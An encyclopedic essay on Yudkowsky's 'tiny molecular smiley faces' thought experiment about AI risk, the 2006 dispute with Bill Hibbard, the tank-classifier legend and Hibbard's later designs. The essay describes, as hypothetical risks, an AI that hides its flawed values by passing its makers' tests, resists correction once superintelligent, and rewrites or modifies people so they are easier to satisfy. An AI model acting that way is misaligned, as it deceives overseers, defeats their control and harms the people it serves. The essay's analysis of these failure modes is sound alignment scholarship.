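# The "tiny molecular smiley faces" example in arguments about AI risk since 2008

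## The example and the chapter it comes from

The smiley-face example is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers train an AI to value human smiles, and while the AI is weak, it earns them by being useful to people. Later it becomes a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and can build things out of single molecules. Its learned concept of a smile turns out to include microscopic pictures of smiley faces. These are much easier to make than happy people, so the AI fills the galaxy with them.

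Eliezer Yudkowsky published the example in 2008. When he drafted it, in 2006, he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had also proposed the term "Friendly AI" for the problem of building a powerful AI with reliably good effects. He was criticising a plan by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who wrote about computer visualisation and, from 2001, about making very intelligent machines safe. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him. Other writers have since used the example to illustrate goals that a machine fulfils in a way nobody wanted, while some critics have called the scenario incoherent. The arrival of language models started a further dispute about what the example had predicted.

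### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and wanted them to love people. The piece is a three-page column in the periodical *Computer Graphics* that condenses a book draft. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm a human, but Hibbard distrusted such rules because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. He did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He argued that intelligence depends on learning, and that learning depends on values that encourage some behaviours and discourage others, so safety had to be built into the values.

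His plan combines two kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answers, and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The result is often a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "smile" and "not a smile". In reinforcement learning, the trainer rewards some of the system's behaviour instead of supplying right answers, and the system learns to do more of what was rewarded.

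Hibbard proposed starting with relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then "hard-wire" what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their innate emotional values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever a complex machine had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would treat those predictions as values too.

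Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised a single number, such as average human happiness, might find its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died. He recommended a mother's love as the model instead, since a mother values each child separately, and he suggested adding measures such as health and wealth. Yudkowsky's quotation from the column stops just before this passage, which makes Hibbard look less cautious than he was. However, Hibbard's warning is about how to add up happiness across people, while Yudkowsky was asking what the machine would recognise as happiness.

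### The passage in the 2008 chapter

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is a collection of essays by different writers on pandemics, physics disasters and other threats to humanity as a whole. The chapter by Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, runs from page 308 to page 345, and the smiley face example takes up about two of those pages.

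The chapter opens with Yudkowsky's claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Humans can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. He thought this method was worthless for AI, because any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He worried about builders who confidently and mistakenly believed their machine would be friendly. He did not think ignorance was deadly in itself, provided the builders knew they were ignorant.

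Yudkowsky sorts such mistakes into two categories, philosophical failure and technical failure, which he describes as informal and fuzzy. A philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. His example is an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system. The programmer has fixed a means, and the AI cannot revise that decision when it discovers that the means does not make people happy. A technical failure happens when code runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. Hibbard's paragraph is the example of technical failure. Yudkowsky's objection there is that Hibbard's procedure would not produce machines that want people to be happy, and he does not object to the goal itself.

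Yudkowsky begins with an old story about an army neural network that learned to recognise the weather when its makers thought it was recognising tanks. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections.) His moral is that many different rules can agree on every example in a training set and disagree about things outside it, so the training set alone does not determine which rule the network has learned. Next he supposes a network that has learned to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asks whether it would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with the smiling humans. Then he supposes an AI with that network hard-wired as its values, and with the power that Hibbard had imagined for it, and asks, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

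Getting from one misfiled picture to a whole galaxy takes an extra idea, which later writers usually express with the term utility function. This is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, which the AI then acts to make as high as possible. Yudkowsky writes no formula, but a simple version of his scenario would be

U(outcome) = the number of things in that outcome that the classifier labels "smile".

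If only human faces get the label, U rises when more people smile, but if molecular smileys get it too, people add almost nothing to U. Suppose one picture takes ten thousand carbon atoms. A gram of carbon then yields about five billion billion pictures, compared with some eight billion living human faces. The AI in this version chooses the pictures because they can far outnumber human faces, not because it dislikes people or has malfunctioned.

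In the text that Bostrom and Cirkovic printed, Yudkowsky argues that nobody would notice the problem in time because the AI's behaviour changes with its context while its values stay the same. During development, the programmers are cleverer than the AI and can rewrite it without its consent. The only way it can bring about anything in the "smiling human faces" category is to do the tasks people set it, as its makers intended, so it passes every test. Later, the AI is cleverer than its makers and has its own nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, so it can produce smiley faces directly. If its makers object, it may resist correction and would probably win.

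Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that a superintelligence would know its makers had not meant this. Programmers joke about a "Do What I Mean" instruction that they wish computers had. He pointed out that ordinary chips do not obey it and that nothing in Hibbard's proposal would supply it. Because "the code is the AI," an AI does not get to review its code and hand it back if something is wrong. Somebody could perhaps program an AI to treat having the wrong code as a problem, but that takes work and can also fail. If the programmers had defined "what I mean" as their own satisfaction with the program, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains until they were perfectly satisfied. Yudkowsky called Do-What-I-Mean a major technical challenge, but he did not call this outcome inevitable.

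The scenario requires three things. The classifier has to group tiny molecular smiley faces with human smiles, the AI has to act on that classifier despite whatever else it knows about people, and the problem has to stay hidden until it is too late to correct. Much of the later argument depends on which of these a given writer finds hard to believe.

### The tank story

In Yudkowsky's telling, the US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took two hundred photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They trained the network on fifty of each kind, and it then classified all of the remaining hundred correctly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest on sunny days. Holding back half the photographs for testing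 was the right precaution, but it didn't reveal the problem because both halves had the same flaw.

Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal because he could find no first-hand report. Gwern Branwen searched for one in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the episode probably never happened. The versions Branwen collected go back to 1992 and contradict one another. In some, the photos of tanks are sunny and those of the forest are cloudy. In others, the network compares American tanks with Russian ones or uses the angle of the shadows. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky attributed the error to two rolls of film developed differently. Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s.

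Laveen Kanal and a colleague did real research on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. A study from the same project describes a processing step that removes the images' absolute brightness, the kind of cue that misled the network in the legend.

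Yudkowsky's logical point, that a finite set of examples is compatible with many rules, does not depend on the tank story. Branwen also mentions a classifier from 2016 that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its makers trained it badly on purpose, to find out whether people would notice, so it proves that such classifiers can exist but gives little evidence of how often competent people build one by accident. Losing the tank story therefore weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because the passage is left with no documented case of a careful team being fooled in this way and no indication of how common the problem is.

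Branwen recommends dropping the tank story, using real examples of biased data, and paying more attention to larger risks, such as AI systems that optimise for the wrong utility function. The smiley-face example is about a risk of that larger kind. An important difference from the tank story is that Yudkowsky's AI makes the objects its classifier gets wrong, whereas the army's network fails on photographs someone else took. Even if the tank story were true, it would be evidence only that a classifier can make such errors, not that an AI would make the objects that cause them.

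### From draft to reprint

Hibbard objected before the example was published. In 2006 Yudkowsky posted drafts of his two chapters for the book and asked readers to point out gross mistakes. On 5 June Hibbard (2006) replied on four mailing lists with *Re: Two draft papers*, complaining that the draft confused his idea with the army's network, assumed an incompetent version of the idea and ignored his newer work. That work included a 2004 paper in which machines keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reinforcement, so there is no fixed recogniser to hard-wire.

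The next day Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he attacked, and he had wanted a journal citation. (He called the journal a peer-reviewed AI journal, though Hibbard introduces the piece as a column.) He told Hibbard that he was arguing the proposal would destroy the world, and did not claim that the smiley line was merely a question. But he promised a footnote with a link to any response Hibbard wrote, and a note that Hibbard thought the criticism misdirected.

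In a further message, on 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) said he planned to note in the footnote that Hibbard's proposal had changed to a two-layer system, and to cite the 2004 paper there. He kept the 2001 quotation, saying that no paragraph in the 2004 paper would be as clear to an outsider. He also thought both versions of the proposal had the same fault, because an AI that can tell a smiley from a smile may not classify the two as its makers would.

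The published chapter includes the footnote but omits part of it. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft dated 31 August, thanked Hibbard among the commenters and reported in the note that Hibbard regarded his 2001 proposal as superseded by the 2004 one. The version that Bostrom and Cirkovic published keeps the reference to Hibbard's critique and the mention of a two-layer system. It omits the statement that one proposal had replaced the other and the note's citation of the 2004 paper, which now appears only in the reference list. Readers of the book would not learn that Hibbard had already abandoned the idea Yudkowsky was criticizing. The reference list also gives the address of Hibbard's web page for Yudkowsky's answer. A persistent reader could still find that answer through *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), which linked to both sides of the exchange.

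The main text barely changed after Hibbard's protest. The printed book keeps the smiley sentence that he quoted to Yudkowsky in June 2006, changing only the form of the citation. Nearby, Yudkowsky had claimed in the August draft that an AI of superhuman intelligence "surely could not be modified without its consent", but in the book he calls such modification "very unlikely". He was still revising in 2007, the year he gives in the printed text as the time of writing. He also offers a free copy of the chapter (Yudkowsky 2008) on his website, labelled as a draft with a 2007 copyright.

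*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2012), a chapter in the Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, reprints the passage, almost certainly including the smiley question. The chapter has the footnotes on the tank story and on Hibbard, and it restores the sentence about the superseded proposal. In a commentary published with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen complains about the tank story and quotes the line that jumps forward to a superhumanly intelligent AI. In the 2008 text, the smiley question comes between those two passages, and the Hibbard footnote is attached to the question.

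Allen had first heard the tank story more than twenty-five years earlier and did not think it taught anybody much. He wrote that Yudkowsky's warnings about the wrong target and the untested context were hard to fault, but about as practical as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. He objected most to the jump to superhuman machines, because the risks might depend on how such machines were engineered, and Yudkowsky had given no clue about that.

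## Hibbard's case that he was misrepresented

Hibbard's grievance was more personal than Allen's because the plan under attack was his own. He set out his case in messages of 5, 7 and 15 June 2006 and on the web page *Reply to AIRisk*. He already knew Yudkowsky's work well. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of Hibbard's writings, includes his critiques of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, from 2003, and of its theory of "collective volition", from 2005.

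One complaint in Hibbard's first message, that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation, is a disagreement about how AI would work. The other two, about the army's network and the replaced proposal, are about fair quotation.

### The army's neural network

Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using a neural network like the one in the tank story. The 2001 column supports him, because in it he names no algorithm for recognising happiness. He mentions neural networks once, as an example of the learning machines that many AI researchers were working on.

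Hibbard thought of reinforcement learning as a type of problem that many different algorithms might solve. His examples included biological evolution, in which survival and reproduction reinforce some mutations, and the scientific method, in which successful predictions reinforce some theories. He believed that human brains are also reinforcement learners, running on algorithms nobody had yet discovered, and that an army network that mistook clouds for tanks was no evidence about what those algorithms could do. On his web page, he accused Yudkowsky of confusing all of reinforcement learning with feed-forward neural networks, in which signals travel from input to output without looping back.

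Yudkowsky answered that the tank story illustrated a general problem with supervised learning, and that Hibbard had not produced any algorithm that avoided it. He complained that someone who makes a vague proposal can always tell a critic that the real algorithm will be different.

Hibbard's wording gives Yudkowsky some support. On 7 June Hibbard wrote that he now repudiated "supervised learning of hard-wired values". Eight days later he explained that by "supervised learning" in the 2001 text he had meant reinforcement learning with an outside trainer. That is not the term's usual meaning, and the phrase does not occur in the 2001 column.

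Hibbard was right that a reader could conclude he had proposed a network like the army's, and Yudkowsky could have prevented this with one sentence. But removing the network would not have answered the objection, which applies to any method of learning from labelled examples.

### The contradiction argument

Hibbard based his complaint about poor implementation on a prediction that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build machines that read human faces, voices and body language more accurately than people do. Such a machine would not mistake a molecular picture for a person. On his web page he added that even feed-forward networks could learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones, and that face recognition systems were already identifying people in surveillance video.

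From this he argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself. He stated the first two premises below and left the third implicit.

1. The AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy, since otherwise it could not fill the galaxy with anything.
2. The same AI lacks the intelligence to tell a tiny smiley from a real human face.
3. Any AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy can make distinctions that people find trivial.
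4. Therefore no AI can fit both of the descriptions in premises 1 and 2, and the scenario is impossible.

Hibbard told Yudkowsky that "inconsistent assumptions can be used to demonstrate anything." In standard logic, every conclusion follows from a contradiction, so an argument with contradictory assumptions establishes nothing. On his web page, Hibbard attributed the mistake to a "preference for drama over reason".

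The argument is strong, because Yudkowsky's AI has to pass its makers' tests and later defeat their attempts to correct it, which would take a very good understanding of people. It is hard to see how such an AI could mistake a picture for a person. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar point in a comment under Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories* (2008). Legg thought that a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions, so it would not confuse happy faces with happy people. He added that it might still turn the world into happy faces if they were its goal.

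Legg's qualification points to the problem with premise 2. Yudkowsky had asked how the network would classify a smiley face. On 12 June he agreed that a superintelligence could tell one from a human smile, but denied that it would therefore classify them as its makers wished. Hibbard partly gave way. He had written of an AI that recognises humans "as accurately as any human", and he agreed that Yudkowsky's alternative, "classify in the same way humans do", was better wording. Yet on his web page, which links to the message containing that concession, Hibbard still describes Yudkowsky as assuming an AI that cannot tell smiley faces from human smiles. On this point Hibbard misdescribed Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky had made the mistake easy by putting his example straight after a story about a network that actually failed at its task. Richard Loosemore, another critic of the example, later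 endorsed Hibbard's argument.

Hibbard's own 2001 design also raises a difficulty for premise 3. Its hard-wired values come from "relatively simple machines", which could be much less capable than the machine acting on those values. Hibbard could answer that even a simple recogniser would be better than a human by then. But this is a forecast about engineering, and a scenario in which it turns out wrong is not self-contradictory.

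### Intelligence or friendliness

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning could not produce a very capable machine, which would be a failure of intelligence, or that it could produce one but the machine would harm people, which would be a failure of friendliness. Hibbard considered the army's network a plain failure of intelligence. He thought that in the smiley-face example Yudkowsky had assumed a generally intelligent machine, given it an absurd failure of intelligence in the part that recognises humans, and presented the result as a failure of friendliness.

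Hibbard also said that critics who thought reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence should challenge Eric Baum, a better-known advocate of it whose book *What is Thought?* Hibbard admired. Critics who thought it would produce intelligent but unfriendly machines could reasonably quote Hibbard, he said, but should prove the point in general or at least choose a strong example.

Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about friendliness, and added that he did not believe reinforcement learning was adequate for intelligence either. Hibbard responded to the second point that "if it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat," so Yudkowsky should regard its friendliness as moot.

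This was hasty, because Yudkowsky could doubt that the plan would work and still ask what would happen if it did, just as an engineer can assess the dangers of a reactor that may never run. Hibbard's question was still useful because it made Yudkowsky commit himself to a position. After 12 June, Yudkowsky could not defend the example by saying that the AI might simply be bad at recognising people.

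### The 2004 design and the six conditions

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted a fixed recogniser. He had described its replacement in a short symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (Hibbard, 2004), which divides the machine's learning into two layers.

The recognition layer learns to identify humans and judge whether they are happy. It receives reinforcement when people agree with its judgements. The behaviour layer learns how to act in the world, and its reinforcement is human happiness as the recognition layer currently judges it. Hibbard made this change because machine intelligence would itself transform the world, so it would be safer for the recognition layer to keep learning. He compared the arrangement to human life, in which people learn from one another's expressions and constantly revise how they read them.

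The new design can correct the error in the smiley-face example. If the recognition layer labels a molecular smiley as a happy human, people disagree, the layer loses reinforcement and changes the label, and the behaviour layer is no longer rewarded for making smileys. The 2001 design has no way to correct the recogniser once engineers have hard-wired it. But the new design's correction works only if people notice the mistake in time to act, which they do not in Yudkowsky's scenario.

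In his message of 15 June, Hibbard went further. He argued that people classify things similarly enough to understand one another, so a sufficiently intelligent AI reinforced for agreeing with them will learn to classify things as the human consensus does. He accepted that people disagree about some cases and that no AI could match everybody. But he thought that people were nearly unanimous about what counts as a human, and that a tiny molecular smiley face clearly does not.

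This is a better argument than the one from contradiction. It does not assume that intelligence brings human categories with it, because the AI learns them from what its makers reward. However, it defends the 2004 design, not the paragraph Yudkowsky had quoted. It is also weak because the machine receives only signs of agreement, and Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI might manufacture those signs. There is also a circularity, because the agreement has to come from "the currently recognized set of humans" and the recognition layer decides who belongs to that set. If something that was not human were ever recognized as human, it would have a say in later corrections.

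Hibbard had also told Yudkowsky what a fair scenario would look like. If Yudkowsky could not prove his case in general, he should describe a superintelligence that met six conditions:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as humans evolve, perhaps into superintelligences themselves.
2. It counts people who have died as maximally unhappy, so it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
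3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to increase or reduce their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It develops models of all humans and of what makes each of them happy in the long term.
6. It develops models of how people interact and how this affects their happiness.

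Some of these were already in the 2004 paper, including the treatment of the dead and the extra weight on unhappiness. Hibbard argued that if Yudkowsky could find a failure only in a weaker scenario, that would show only that his criticism depended on using a weaker scenario.

Yudkowsky said the list was not germane to his criticism, and he was right about most of it. The rules about death, population and unhappiness, like the warning in his 2001 column, deal only with adding up happiness across people. The condition about recognition is relevant, but it assumes the point in dispute. An AI that classifies as humans do cannot, by definition, count molecular smileys as smiling people, so the smiley-face example could not arise on Hibbard's terms. Other disasters were still possible, and Hibbard later identified one himself.

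### Whether it was fair to quote the 2001 text

Yudkowsky kept the old paragraph because he found it clearer for outsiders and space was short. He also said that he was using a published idea as an example of failure, not trying to present Hibbard's current views. He told Hibbard that if Hibbard now thought hard-wiring was a terrible idea, he ought to accept its publication as a warning to others.

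Hibbard had repudiated the hard-wiring but was not certain it would end badly, because the superintelligence might see that people would be happier if it changed the design. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 text, though he saw no chance of that.

Hibbard's best reply was that if Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old design and the new one, he should demonstrate the fault in the new one, which would be fairer and make a stronger case. Yudkowsky answered again that the later paragraphs were less clear. That is a good reason to quote the old paragraph, but it does not explain why he could not describe the new design in a sentence or two of his own.

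Yudkowsky had also said how he would want critics to treat *Creating Friendly AI*, an earlier work of his whose approach he had since given up. He would not like to see it quoted as an example of what not to do, but he could not justly prevent it. He would ask the critic to make clear that he had moved on, and would be "rightly offended" by any suggestion that it was still his approach. The printed chapter does not make this clear for Hibbard, because the footnote lost the sentence saying that one proposal had superseded the other. It was fair to criticise the 2001 idea, but Hibbard had good reason to complain that readers could take it for his current one. The August 2006 draft contains the missing sentence, which suggests that Yudkowsky had not set out to hide the change.

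Yudkowsky's description of the source is harder to defend. He called it a peer-reviewed AI journal on 6 June, then repeated the claim of peer review on 12 June and in *Magical Categories*, where he cited it as part of his evidence that he was not attacking a straw man.

The text was almost certainly not peer-reviewed, and *Computer Graphics*, which published it in February 2001, was not an AI journal. It appeared in the magazine's regular VisFiles column, and Hibbard opened it by remarking that it was about machine intelligence instead of visualization. His page for the book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), describes it as a 2,500-word summary of the book. In *Goodbye*, written when he gave up VisFiles, Hibbard (2003) counted the piece among his own columns, recalled the privilege of writing the column and inviting other contributors, and thanked three people for editorial support, but did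 not mention referees.

Hibbard did not correct the claim in his reply of 15 June, and he called the piece a "paper" himself. The error does not make Yudkowsky's target a straw man, since Hibbard had held the view seriously enough to write a book about it, which an academic publisher published in 2002. But the error weakens the reason Yudkowsky gave for choosing this passage. He had avoided quoting emails because nobody expects them to meet the standards of a journal submission, and a three-page column by a regular columnist does not have to meet those standards either.

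### The error Hibbard admitted

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a different fault, that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction will modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already identified. He also said that a new paper superseded the idea in his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008.

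The AI in this scenario makes no mistake about who is human or who is happy. It understands people well enough to redesign them, so the contradiction argument does not apply. The scenario also meets all six conditions that Hibbard set in 2006. Nobody has to die, the population can stay the same, and the AI can begin with the unhappiest people and use excellent models of everyone. Yudkowsky had described a very similar outcome in his chapter, where a superintelligence rewrites its programmers' brains until they are perfectly satisfied, but he had not used it against Hibbard.

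Hibbard still maintained that the claim about tiny smiling faces was wrong, and he concluded that his admission made the argument moot. It was moot in the sense that he no longer defended the plan, but finding one fault in a design does not show that another alleged fault is absent. By admitting the error, he also conceded Yudkowsky's broader conclusion that Hibbard's procedure would not produce the machines he wanted. The admission somewhat weakens the complaint about the outdated quotation as well. In 2006 Hibbard had said he did not yet repudiate anything in the 2004 paper, but he now accepted that the 2004 idea had a serious error too.

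The new paper was Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), written for a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hibbard thought a machine must be powerful to learn human values accurately, but must already have learned them to be safe. He proposed dividing the work between two agents to solve this problem.

The first agent only learns. It observes people interacting with one another and with many separate AI systems of roughly human ability, then reports the most probable model of what it saw, including a model of each person's values. Hibbard proved, within his mathematical framework, that this agent does nothing except report the model accurately. The proof works because the agent chooses its model based only on the recorded past and does not predict what its report will cause.

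The second agent acts in the world, and it uses the model to rate possible futures. In simplified notation, let r(d, t, F) be the rating from 0 to 1 that person d, with the values they hold at time t, would give to a future F. Hibbard first considers scoring each future by

U(F) = the average over all people d of f(r(d, later, F)),

where "later" means after the AI has acted. The function f rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones, so the AI gains most by helping those who are worst off. But an AI using this formula can raise U by changing the people who will do the rating. Hibbard therefore replaces it with

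U(F) = the average over all people d of f(r(d, now, F)).

Suppose the AI can either cure a woman's illness or alter her brain so that she is content with anything. She would rate her situation at 0.8 after the cure and at 1 after the alteration, so the first formula favours altering her brain. Today she would rate the cure at 0.8 and the alteration at 0.1, so the second formula favours the cure. To get present-day ratings of a future, the AI has its model of today's woman explore an interactive simulation of that future and rate it.

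The average covers a fixed list of people that the designers draw up at the start. Hibbard fixed the list to remove any motive for creating new people who are easy to please, and this also excludes molecular smileys, so they cannot add to the score. The people on the list would presumably give a galaxy full of smileys a very low rating. The repaired design therefore does not use the kind of recogniser that Yudkowsky's example needs, although a bad enough error in the AI's models of people could still cause it to act wrongly.

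Hibbard admitted that he could not prove the second agent safe in every respect. The simulated woman looks at a future without living in it, and human preferences do not really meet the mathematical requirements for a utility function. He argued that the agent would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate that close to zero, but this argument depends on how accurate the models are. A permanent list also becomes outdated as people are born and values change, so Hibbard thought the AI should redefine its utility function from time to time, and he acknowledged that this could create other risks.

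Despite the quarrel, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, awarded the paper its prize for the best safety paper at the conference, and Hibbard became a research associate there in December 2012. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that the paper had been largely forgotten but that he was still proud of it. He still thought it an open question how people today would rate futures in which their own values had changed.

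## Yudkowsky's reply: telling things apart is not classifying them as intended

Hibbard thought that only a stupid machine could put a molecular smiley in the same category as a human smile. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could easily tell the two apart, but that telling two things apart does not settle whether they belong in the same category. A person can tell a chihuahua from a Great Dane and still call both dogs.

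Yudkowsky gave this reply in his emails of 6 and 12 June 2006 and expanded it in *Magical Categories*, which he posted on 24 August 2008. Most of the post is about an AI that draws the boundary of "smile" in the wrong place. In a few sentences near the end, he makes a separate argument about an AI that draws the boundary perfectly and still does something horrible.

### Two classifications that fit the same examples

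Yudkowsky uses "discriminate" for noticing that two things differ and "classify" for sorting things into those that belong to a category and those that don't. A computer stores a photograph as a string of ones and zeros, so it can discriminate between two photographs by checking whether the strings match. To classify them, it also needs a rule for deciding which photographs belong, and the photographs don't contain that rule. A picture of a camouflaged tank has no tag marking it as a positive example, and it is one only for somebody who is looking for tanks.

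In his message of 12 June to Hibbard, Yudkowsky reversed the tank story. He imagined that the researchers had wanted a network to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. With the same photographs, the same labels and a slightly different learning algorithm, they could have ended up with a network that detected tanks instead. He added that even a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the original task of detecting tanks. That claim was too strong, because a network's size can affect which rule it learns, but he was right that size alone does not guarantee that it will learn the rule its makers intended.

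In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI trains on eleven labelled items, becomes a superintelligence and then encounters eleven new items without labels.

| Items | Label in training | What the makers want | A rival classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| One new smile | None | Smile | Smile |
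| Two molecular smileys | None | Not a smile | Smile |
| Two new frowns, two new cats, two galaxies and two nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |

Both classifications match all eleven training labels, and they disagree only about the molecular smileys. Yudkowsky does not say what rules might produce them, but "a smile on a human face" would produce the makers' classification and "two eyes above a mouth that curves upwards" could produce the other. There are 2^11, or 2,048, ways to sort the eleven new items, and the training labels alone do not exclude any of them.

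According to Yudkowsky, the correct classification is the one the AI's makers want, but the AI chooses one based on how it learns. The makers labeled the training data according to what they wanted. He compares these labels to a shadow cast by the intended concept, and many different concepts can cast the same shadow.

The 2006 version of the example contrasted smiles with dogs instead of the frowns used in the later version. A learner could have labeled all of that training data correctly by responding to any human face, smiling or not. Adding frowns to the training set removes that possibility, which shows that better examples do help.

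### The counting argument

Yudkowsky counted the possible ways of sorting small black-and-white images to show how many concepts can fit the same labels. The reasoning is easier to follow with two-pixel images. Each pixel is black or white, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible images. A concept in his sense assigns "yes" or "no" to every image, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible concepts. Labelling three of the four images eliminates 14 concepts, and the remaining two classify the fourth image differently.

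Yudkowsky's image is 256 pixels on each side, which makes 65,536 pixels. The numbers are then

possible images = 2^65536

possible concepts = 2^(2^65536).

The number of images alone has 19,729 digits. Each new labelled image halves the number of concepts that still fit, so 2^(2^65536 − n) remain after n different images. A million labelled photographs would subtract only a million from the exponent 2^65536. Any image outside the training set is a smile under exactly half of the remaining concepts. A learner that relied on elimination alone would therefore need a label for every possible image to identify the concept.

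The count proves that a learner with no preference among the concepts that fit its data could not predict anything about a new image. Every learner that does predict has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some concepts over others that fit the data equally well, such as a preference for simple rules. The count supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

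The count shows that anyone who expects an AI to leave molecular smileys out of the smiles must rely on some fact about how the AI learns. It does not show which concept a real learner will favour, so it cannot establish that the AI will include them. The same enormous number applies to recognising cats or handwritten digits, and programs learn to do both from a tiny fraction of the possible images. Nearly all the concepts in the count are patternless lists of yes-or-no labels that no practical learner would arrive at.

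People learn from limited examples too, and they mostly agree about new cases. In his answer of 15 June, Hibbard inferred from this that a superintelligence that learned by reinforcement, as he thought human brains do, would classify things within the range of human opinion. This is a good objection to predicting disaster from the count alone, a step that later critics also attacked. But reinforcement learning may not be what makes people agree. People also have similar bodies and brains and grow up among other people, and Hibbard gave no reason to think that an AI that differed in these ways would have the same inductive bias.

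### Why Yudkowsky expected a mismatch

Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason to think that an AI's bias would differ from its makers' where it mattered. His reason was that "smile", as Hibbard used it, is an "unnatural category", whose boundary depends on what people value. Somebody sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard would exclude a painted or molecular smile because he knows what he wants his AI to do, and Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was using this knowledge without noticing.

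New technology can also create cases that the old examples do not settle. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether doctors should keep her alive. He imagines training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it whether ending her life support would be murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so nobody labelling those pictures would have had to think about what makes her case difficult, and the AI could not learn it from the labels.

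The Schiavo case supports Yudkowsky's general point better than it supports the smiley-face example. People disagreed bitterly about Schiavo, but almost everybody would agree that a molecular smiley is not a happy human, as Hibbard had pointed out. People do say that a smiley is smiling, though, so much depends on whether the AI has learned "smile" or "happy human". Hibbard's 2001 column asked for machines that recognise human happiness.

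Yudkowsky also argued that the error looks stupid because people search for plans that serve their own goals. A plan that serves those goals badly seems foolish to them, so they expect any intelligent machine to reject it. He told Hibbard on 6 June that he had made this mistake himself for some years, and *Magical Categories* calls it "anthropomorphic optimism". A "magical category" is a simple word, such as "good" or "smile", that a designer relies on to specify everything the AI should do, without explaining how the AI would learn what the designer means by it.

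Yudkowsky told Hibbard that brute intelligence could not remove the apparent stupidity. Hibbard was not persuaded and asked, "Is stupidity a problem that cannot be solved by throwing brute intelligence at it?" Yudkowsky could accept that enough intelligence would let an AI learn the human consensus, but he denied that intelligence alone would make the AI use that consensus to classify the things it values.

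### Why training would not correct the error

In his message of 6 June, Yudkowsky argued that trainers would never get the chance to correct an AI in time for treating a molecular smiley as a smile. A young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so it is not corrected for making them. By the time it can, it is a superintelligence, and its makers' frowns matter very little to it compared with the smileys it is producing.

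This argument has an obvious gap. Engineers can draw smileys, label them "not a smile" and put them in the training set before an AI is able to build any. They could also add dolls, statues and photographs. This would probably fix the exact mistake in the example, and engineers who had read Yudkowsky's chapter would have known to do it.

Yudkowsky replied that there are no "bandaids" for the general problem. An AI that has learned to reject smileys might still accept a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face. If its category is happiness, it might accept a tiny program with a happiness counter set to a googolplex. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, and the unlisted ones matter more when the AI is powerful, because it searches for whatever scores highest and can then build it. A classifier that only sorts photographs can do well if it is right about the things people usually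 photograph, but one that an AI uses as its values has to be right about anything the AI might be able to make.

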